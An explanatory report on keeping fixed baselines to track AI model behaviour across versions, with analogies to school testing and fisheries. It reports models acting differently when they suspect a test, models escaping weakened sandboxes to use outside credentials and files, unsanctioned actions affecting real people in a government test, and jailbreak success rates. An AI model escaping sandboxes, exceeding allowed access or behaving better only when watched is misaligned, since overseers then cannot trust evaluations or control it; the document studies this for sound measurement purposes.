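NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to check whether the 1986 results were real. The final report was *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), it concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, and that pupils were back at their 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent fall probably arose because the 1986 test had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. The recovery also counts against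 Chall's explanation, since reading would probably not have recovered so quickly after a lasting change in how schools taught it.

Some doubt remained, and NAEP again chose not to publish the 1986 figures. But anyone who compared the wording of the questions would have thought the anchor was fixed. The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also recommended that NAEP use a new question to measure long-term trends only after the question had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

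NAEP then kept a separate test for long-term trends, with the same booklets and procedures each time, while its main test continued to change. Zwick (1992) notes in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* that NAEP also became much more cautious about seemingly minor changes. For an AI developer, these would include reordering the prompts, adding a line to the hidden instructions or raising the limit on answer length.

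An anchor's meaning can change even under identical conditions. Kolen describes a NAEP science question about acid rain that became easier over several assessments, presumably because the news covered acid rain more, rather than because pupils had become better at science. NAEP's analysts check for such questions and drop those that have changed a great deal. They may occasionally discard evidence of real progress, because a question also becomes easier when pupils learn more.

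Kolen also describes Goldstein's 1983 argument that measuring absolute trends may not be useful if some questions become easier over time and others harder. Goldstein preferred to compare groups tested at the same time, such as boys and girls, and follow the gap between them. This needs no anchor, but it has the same weakness as a leaderboard, because the gap could stay the same while both groups declined. NAEP has continued to measure absolute trends, which seems better for anyone who needs to know whether things are getting worse overall.

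### Fixed tests across AI versions

Several researchers have put the same questions to successive AI models. Readers can use each study to check whether the models drift steadily in one direction or jump in both directions.

Besides programming, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on mathematics, sensitive questions and several other tasks:

| Task | GPT-4, March → June 2023 | GPT-3.5, March → June 2023 |
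|---|---|---|
| Correctly identifying prime numbers | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Correctly counting "happy numbers" (a puzzle about digits) | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Answering sensitive questions directly (lower is safer) | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Answering them after a popular jailbreak (lower is safer) | 78% → 31% | 100% → 96% |

GPT-4 became worse at both mathematical tasks and more cautious with sensitive questions, while GPT-3.5 improved at the mathematics. These changes are too large to be chance. When the researchers asked one version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 3 to 7 per cent of the answers differed, depending on the version. Between the March and June versions, 27 per cent differed.

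Several of GPT-4's scores probably changed because the June version often ignored the researchers' instruction to reason step by step. Its average reply to the prime number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. The results are therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4 got worse at following this kind of prompt than that it lost mathematical ability.

An average can also hide much of the change. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes but made a larger number of new ones.

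Comparing two versions can show a jump, but not whether the change will continue. These models are also long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou mention an earlier project, ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found mostly small shifts, below 5 per cent, on some common tests. The size of the change therefore depends heavily on the task.

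### Twelve generations of open models

It takes at least three versions to show whether a change continues or reverses. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested three successive generations from each of four families of open chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All 12 models answered the same 200 questions on each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with every question asked in three different ways.

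Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points between one generation of models and the next. If the models had not changed, the researchers would have expected about 2.2 points from chance. The average was still 7.7 points when model size stayed the same, so the larger size of some newer models doesn't explain the movement.

There are 20 series of three scores, one for each family on each test. Five rose twice, four fell twice and 11 changed direction, so 19 of the 40 steps were falls. If a coin toss had decided each step, about ten series would have changed direction and about five would have fallen twice. The results therefore look like jumps in both directions, with no sign of a general drift towards better or worse.

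A few declines did continue. Gemma's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, fell from 44.8 per cent to 35.2 and then to 29.7. A developer who compared each generation only with the previous one, using an alarm margin of 10 points, would have missed both drops. A comparison with the first generation would have shown a fall of 15.1 points. Finding a series like this among 20 isn't surprising, so it is poor evidence of a steady trend in Gemma. But it does show that checking only against the previous version can miss a cumulative fall in real scores, as the arithmetic predicts.

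The test conditions may have caused some of the changes. Fan and colleagues limited every reply to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, even when the prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning first. A newer model that gave longer explanations might run out of space before reaching its answer. This could have contributed to the fall in Qwen's TruthfulQA score from 51.3 to 24.7 per cent in a single generation. Nobody can check this because the researchers saved only the totals, though their software now saves individual answers too. The team also used non-standard versions of four of the five tests, and all the models were fairly small.

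Fan and colleagues recommend that developers label every such score with the date and exact model version, and repeat the test after each significant release. This is good advice whether or not the changes are steady, because a score can be badly out of date after one generation.

### The same prompts, but different raters

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested models from four companies and later repeated the test on their successors. They used 726 prompts in which specialists tried to provoke harmful answers, half of them with images and half with text alone. People rated how harmful each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers then calculated how often the attacks succeeded:

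| Models | All prompts | Prompts with images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

(Ford and colleagues give lower figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 elsewhere in the paper, which would make the increases larger. The figures here match the overall changes they report.)

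Two model families got worse and two got better. Whether a family improved could also depend on the type of prompt. GPT-5 was much easier than GPT-4o to attack with images and slightly harder to attack with text. A developer who had saved only text prompts would have seen the small improvement and missed the larger decline.

The prompts stayed the same, but the group of raters changed from 17 people for the first set of answers to 12 for the second. Ford and colleagues don't report asking the second group to rate any of the older answers. Their statistical analysis allows for some raters being stricter than others, which helps compare models within one round. But it can't fully separate a change in the models from a change in the raters unless some raters or answers appear in both rounds.

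A general change in strictness can't explain the whole pattern, because it would have moved all four families' scores in the same direction. If the second group was 5 points stricter towards every model, GPT would really have risen by 3 points and Claude by 5, while Pixtral would have fallen by 12 and Qwen by 10. The gap between Pixtral and Claude would still have narrowed by 17 points. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the families moved differently, but weaker evidence of how far each one moved. Giving the new raters a few hundred of the old answers would have largely settled how much of the change came from the raters.

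The newer GPT and Claude models also refused far fewer prompts outright. A refusal counts as harmless, so a model that refuses less has more chances to write something harmful. The increase in harmful answers may partly reflect a decision to make the models more helpful, but those answers are still harmful.

### Why steady drift could be missed

None of these three studies shows a general drift in one direction, but they would have had trouble detecting a slow one. They compare only two or three versions, most of them major releases. Developers may change the training data, training method and model size at once for a major release, so one would expect large jumps. In the earlier example, the model's refusal rate fell by 0.4 points with each version, which adds up to only 0.8 points across three versions. Results on Fan and colleagues' tests vary by more than that through chance alone. Detecting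 such a slow decline would take many closely spaced versions and thousands of prompts.

Kaplan makes a related criticism of earlier studies that track the behaviour of deployed models, including the one by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. None of them reports the smallest change it could have detected, so a finding of no change is hard to interpret. Combining many measures into one score can make the problem worse. In a preliminary experiment on seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, while the overall score did not change.

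A gradual change can also look like a jump. Kaplan trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was harmful. Measurements of the model's internal state shifted steadily as this share increased. But when the model reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until the share reached 90 per cent. Up to 75 per cent, they were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice.

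With reasoning switched off, the same copies gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. These were separately trained copies of one small model, so they don't show what happens over a series of real releases. But a developer who ran a fixed test only with reasoning on could see no change for several versions and then a sudden failure, even if the model had been changing all along. A test specification therefore needs to state whether reasoning is on or off, and Kaplan recommends testing both ways.

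## How fixed anchors lose their value and how to replace them

An anchor can stop being useful even if it is kept unchanged, because the models, the people who use them and the companies that run them all change. A developer who doesn't notice can go on trusting a comparison that no longer works.

### Leaked questions

A test measures ability only if the model hasn't already seen the answers. People publish test questions and discuss them online, so a developer who trains a model on internet text may include them by accident. Suppose one model can answer 80 per cent of a 1,000-question test and its successor only 78 per cent. If the successor has also memorised the answers to 100 of the questions, it gets those right and 78 per cent of the rest, so it scores 80.2 per cent overall and the results don't show the decline.

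A leak shows up as a gap between scores on old questions and scores on new ones of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on roughly 1,200 new questions written to match a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. If the new questions had simply been harder, every model should have scored lower, so memorisation is the better explanation.

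Test developers can keep their questions private, or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets others filter the test out of their training data. Both precautions depend on other people being careful. A test can also lose its value without leaking. If a model developer tries many training methods and always keeps the one that scores best, the models gradually come to suit that particular test.

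Published security flaws carry a similar risk. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 already public vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent. A newer model may have read about more of these flaws in training, although Anthropic may have guarded against that. An engineer at Mozilla also told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 when searching Firefox for bugs. This is better evidence of skill if the bugs were new, because the model couldn't have read about them in training.

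### Scores near the ceiling

Mythos 5.2 missed only about 190 of the 1,829 flaws, so the next model can gain at most 10.4 points on this test, however good it is. A ceiling can also hide a decline. In a common model of test scores, the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent, and a loss of one unit of ability lowers it to 27. When ability is six units above difficulty, the same loss lowers the chance from 99.8 to 99.3 per cent. A developer would need a very large test to notice the second fall.

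METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, reached this point with Mythos 5 in June. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to what the model could do, though the model still occasionally failed to follow subtle instructions. METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone, and it relied partly on other evidence, including a small amount from Anthropic.

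### Tasks that no longer resemble use

A fixed test can remain secret and difficult but no longer match how people use the model. For example, a test might be 90 per cent short questions and 10 per cent agent tasks, where the model works on its own with software tools. The old version of the model behaves safely on 98 per cent of the questions and 90 per cent of the tasks. The new version is just as safe on the questions but falls to 80 per cent on the tasks. Its total score drops by only one point, from 97.2 to 96.2. If half of what users now ask for is agent work, they experience a drop of five points, from 94 to 89.

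Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar case. The new model was broadly comparable to Opus 5 in standard tests of harmful requests and related problems. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards that protect the public product, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work, so some of the drop in refusals may be a side effect of being more useful. A developer who had saved only chat questions would have missed the change, whatever its cause.

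Chen and colleagues cite a similar argument that old leaderboard votes stop representing current performance as people's prompts change and models retire. The developer can check for this by comparing the test with a sample of recent requests. If the two differ, weighting the results to match current use gives a better estimate of what users experience. Results under the original weights still belong beside the new ones, because otherwise a change in what people ask for could look like a change in the model.

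### Old models that disappear or change

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) followed four models for a year, one each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. In September 2025, Facchini gave them a pitch for an invented start-up and asked how much to invest, varying only the founder's name and university. By the following September, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the company hosting DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini had used.

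The remaining model was a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1, which should have stayed the same. Facchini sent it the same 5,400 prompts in each run, but its pattern of bias changed significantly. It still invested more in founders from elite universities, but their advantage shrank to about four fifths of what it had been.

OpenAI may not have touched the weights. Facchini left most settings at the provider's defaults, so a change to those, to the safety filters or to the servers could have had the same effect. The 2025 program also didn't record which model had actually answered, though its code requested the same version. This is one model on one task, but it is awkward for anyone who treats dated names as frozen, as Chen and colleagues did for many of the models on Chatbot Arena. (Their checks on answer length were partly a precaution against this.)

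Google was more open about changing which model a name referred to. From 8 October 2026, it sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer who compared the two by name after that date would have been comparing 3.8 Flash with itself and would have found no drift.

Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice of such changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than they had promised. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. Facchini recommends that every response identify the exact model version and that a change of model trigger a new audit. Developers can also save a model's answers and occasionally send the same questions to the same model name. If the new answers differ from the saved ones by more than two same-day runs differ from each other, the system behind the name has changed.

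Some findings about a retired model also hold for its successors. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 of Facchini's runs, including those on successor models, but the size of the advantage varied. An audit of a retired model may therefore still be a fair guide to the direction of its successor's bias, but a poor guide to its size.

### Who can still run an old model

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its staff can therefore still use an old model as an anchor if they also keep the instructions, settings and software it ran with.

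The promise doesn't give outsiders a way to run the models. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, but that was an exception. Published weights are a safer anchor for outside researchers because they can save a copy and control the settings. For other models, researchers can best prepare by saving prompts, answers and settings while the model is still available.

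Even evaluators who work with the developer may have limited access. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 by sending it prompts through Anthropic's programming interface, with some further information from the company. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. METR calls the same early version "Model 3 Early" in a separate report. Anyone repeating the comparison in a few years would have to know that the two names refer to one model, and would need Anthropic's help to run it.

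Product names can be confusing too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable. When those safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1.

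If Fable 5.1 blocked 400 of a tester's 1,000 cybersecurity prompts, a fall of that size would leave 160 blocked. Fable 5.2 would then answer 240 prompts that Fable 5.1 hadn't answered itself. The score could change a lot even if the two underlying models were equally good, so the tester needs to record which model produced each answer.

### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it. If it misbehaves at a rate u when it suspects nothing and v when it is suspicious, and it is suspicious in a share s of the tests, then

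observed rate = (1 − s)u + sv

If all three stay the same, two versions remain comparable, although the result may be a poor guide to real use. They become difficult to compare when suspicion rises from one version to the next.

Anthropic's figures point to such a rise. Investigators reviewed transcripts from its automated behaviour tests using tools that read a model's internal state. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

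Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the tests it doesn't suspect and never in those it does. If the share of tests it suspects rises from 32 to 43 per cent, the observed rate of misbehaviour falls from 6.8 to 5.7 per cent, although the model would behave no better in real use. Its true rate could even rise from 10 to 11.9 per cent while the observed rate stayed at 6.8.

The blog post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. That seems fair, because nobody can correct the observed rate without knowing both u and v. Researchers can try to estimate them by making the scenario more realistic, or by suppressing the internal signals associated with suspicion and rerunning the test, though either change may affect other behaviour. Among the limitations of its August assessment, Anthropic had itself listed the possibility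 that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Which model to compare with

In one set of tests for the November 2026 release, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The question was how often each model would use credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec reports these results:

| Model | Release | Scenarios with outside credentials or files used |
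|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 3.1% |

The rate fell by 92 per cent compared with Mythos 5. It fell by 0.2 percentage points compared with Opus 5.5, which could easily be chance. If Anthropic had run 1,000 separate scenarios on each model, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.8 points. A true difference of 0.2 points would need about 62,000 scenarios per model to reach twice the standard error.

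Pogorelec and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, both put the improvement in the headline. That is accurate for the Mythos line, but Opus 5.5 had reached almost the same level seven weeks earlier. Someone choosing between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 would have little reason to prefer Mythos 5.2 on this measure.

Mythos 5 also sets a low standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a British government test in which the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If Anthropic kept Mythos 5 as its only anchor, a later model could use outside files in 20 per cent of scenarios and still look like a great improvement. The immediate predecessor, Mythos 5.1, would also be a useful comparison. Anthropic reported that an outside tester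 saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, an incident the company rated low in severity.

Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Suspicion may explain some of the fall in the use of outside files from 39 per cent of scenarios to 3.1 per cent, but a real improvement since Mythos 5 seems likely. If the model still used outside files in 39 per cent of the scenarios it didn't suspect, and in none of the others, it would have to suspect 92 per cent of all scenarios to bring the overall rate down to 3.1 per cent. If it suspected 43 per cent, as it did in different tests, the overall rate would be 22 per cent. It may have been suspicious more often in these scenarios, though, because a deliberately weakened sandbox may look more artificial.

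Suspicion could easily explain the difference from Opus 5.5. On the same assumptions, a rise in suspicion from 36 to 43 per cent would alone lower an observed rate of 3.3 per cent to 2.9. This drop is larger than the observed improvement, so Mythos 5.2 could be slightly worse than Opus 5.5 in cases without suspicion.

The absolute rate also matters. A rate of 3.1 per cent is about one scenario in 32, and comparing it with another Claude model's rate can't show whether that is acceptable. The sandbox had deliberate weaknesses, so the rate doesn't predict how often the model would do the same in ordinary use.

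### Whether the old state is the right standard

Pauly wanted scientists to remember how many fish there used to be. Some ecologists have since objected that the past can be a poor guide to what managers should aim for now.

*Return to Neverland* (Duarte, Conley and colleagues, 2009) examined four coastal ecosystems where nutrients from sources such as farms and sewage had fed the growth of algae. Authorities later reduced the nutrients, expecting the water to return to its earlier condition, but it did not at any of the four sites. The researchers attribute this to other changes over roughly 30 years, which had altered how the ecosystems worked. With only four sites, it is hard to say which changes mattered most, but the result is a good reason not to promise that removing one cause of damage will reverse the damage.

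Campbell, Gray and colleagues (2009) object on different grounds in *Beyond baselines*. They accept that shifting baselines are a useful idea, but argue that deciding what a past ecosystem looked like, and whether to rebuild it, involves value judgments that historical data can't settle. They want social scientists and people who depend on the sea to help make them.

Both objections are stronger against using the old state as a target than against using it as a measure. Duarte and colleagues needed the earlier records to find that the ecosystems had not recovered. A manager can decide that 100 tonnes of cod is no longer a sensible goal for the bay and still report how far the stock is below that level.

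People who have only a recent baseline can mistake a species' partial recovery for an unnatural increase. In *Lifting baselines to address the consequences of conservation success*, Roman, Dunphy-Daly and colleagues (2015) describe how many people see returning ocean predators, such as seals, as invaders because they grew up when the animals were scarce. The researchers recommend raising the baseline as the animals return. If the cod in the invented bay doubled from 22 to 44 tonnes, the stock would still be less than half of what it was in 1950.

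An old AI model can also be the wrong standard. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. The new model looks much less cautious when judged by the old rate of blocking, but it is better if most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless. To find out, a developer has to test both versions on the same requests and count the harmful ones that got through separately from the harmless ones that were blocked.

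Reports can use both a fixed baseline and a current one, so that no single baseline has to serve every purpose. The World Meteorological Organization, for example, updates its standard 30-year climate averages every decade so that forecasters can say whether a month is unusual for the present climate, and keeps 1961 to 1990 as a reference for long-term change. An AI developer could likewise report a model's change since the last release, its change since a fixed early release, and its result against a current safety requirement. Readers could then see if a model had improved on a bad predecessor but still didn't meet the requirement.

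### Replacing an anchor

The best time to replace an anchor is while it still works. The developer runs the old and new tests on the same versions of the model and calculates

link = average of (old-test score − new-test score)

Here a developer who wants a harder test still has working copies of three versions:

| Version | Old test | New test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 80.5 | 11.5 |
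| 2 | 91.0 | 78.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |

The link between the two tests is 12 points. If version 4 scores 77 on the new test, that corresponds to about 89 on the old one, 3 points below version 1. Without the overlap, the developer would have no way to join the old series, which ends at 90, to the new one, which starts at 77. The earlier decline would drop out of the record, as the bay's did when a new scientist took over.

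The three differences vary by about half a point, which gives the link a standard error of about 0.3 points. Three versions are too few to estimate that error well or to show whether one link suits both good and bad versions. When scores on the old test are close to its ceiling, the difference between the tests changes with the model's quality, so the developer needs versions of widely different quality and may have to fit a curve.

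A leak damages the link as well. If version 3 had memorised some of the old questions, its old score would be too high, the link would be too large, and every later version would look better than it was. The link should therefore rest on versions trained before the leak. (When the replacement is a new AI judge, the developer gives both judges the same saved answers instead.)

Google DeepMind could have used this method for its Gemini model cards in the summer of 2026, when readers couldn't add up the results because the tests had changed. Running Gemini 3.5 Flash on the August test as well would have shown directly how far 3.7 Flash had moved from 3.5 Flash.

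The developer should also record who changed the anchor, when and why, along with the overlap scores and the estimated link. People who want a release to go ahead are more likely to find fault with a test the model has failed than with one it has passed. Some of those faults will be real, but a record lets others check whether the corrections always helped the newest model.

The same record should include any threshold, as a number if possible. In a trial of help with biological research, graders estimated that reproducing the experts' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next danger threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what result would have reached the threshold. If nobody writes that down beforehand, each new figure can seem only a little higher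 than the last acceptable one.

The developer should keep the original test, with its scoring instructions and saved answers, even after they stop using it routinely. A leaked or saturated test may still be useful for testing older models, and someone may later find a mistake in the link between the old and new tests that they can correct only with the original data.

### How linking errors add up

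A developer who replaces the test many times has to add one link to another, and their errors add up too. If the errors are independent and each has a typical size s, their variances add, so the typical error after k links is

√(s² + s² + … + s²) = s√k

An error of 0.5 points per link therefore grows to 2 points after 16 links, rather than 8, because some errors are upward and others downward, so they partly cancel.

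A bias doesn't cancel. If every link is wrong by b points in the same direction, the total is kb. With a random error of 0.5 points and a bias of only 0.2 points per link, the results are:

| Links | Typical random error | Total bias | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 36 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the two squares. The bias starts much smaller than the random error but overtakes it at the seventh link.

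Random linking error can hide a steady decline only for a while. If a model loses 0.4 points between one link and the next, it has lost 6.4 points after 16 links, more than three times the typical random error. Bias is more dangerous because it grows at the same rate as the decline. If each new test favours the current model by 0.4 points, the two cancel, and the linked scores stay level however long the decline continues.

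Such a bias could easily arise without dishonesty. A team that writes each new test after studying the current model's answers may drop questions that seem unfair to it, much as the practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study relaxed their rules after seeing a model's mistakes. Asking people who haven't seen the results to choose the questions would help. A longer overlap would also help, but only by reducing the random error.

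Replacing the test less often reduces both kinds of error. With four links instead of 16, the typical random error is 1 point and the bias in the example is 0.8 points. Linking every new test directly to the original, rather than to the previous one, keeps the random error at 0.5 points and the bias at 0.2 points, however many times the test is replaced. This works only while the original test can still measure the models used for the link.

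A developer can also check the chain by running the original test again on a recent model, if the test hasn't leaked or become too easy. If the random error accumulated over 16 links is typically 2 points, a gap of 3 points between the linked score and the direct one could be chance, but a gap of 6 would be strong evidence of bias. If the first model still runs, the developer can avoid the chain by giving the newest test to the first and latest models on the same day.
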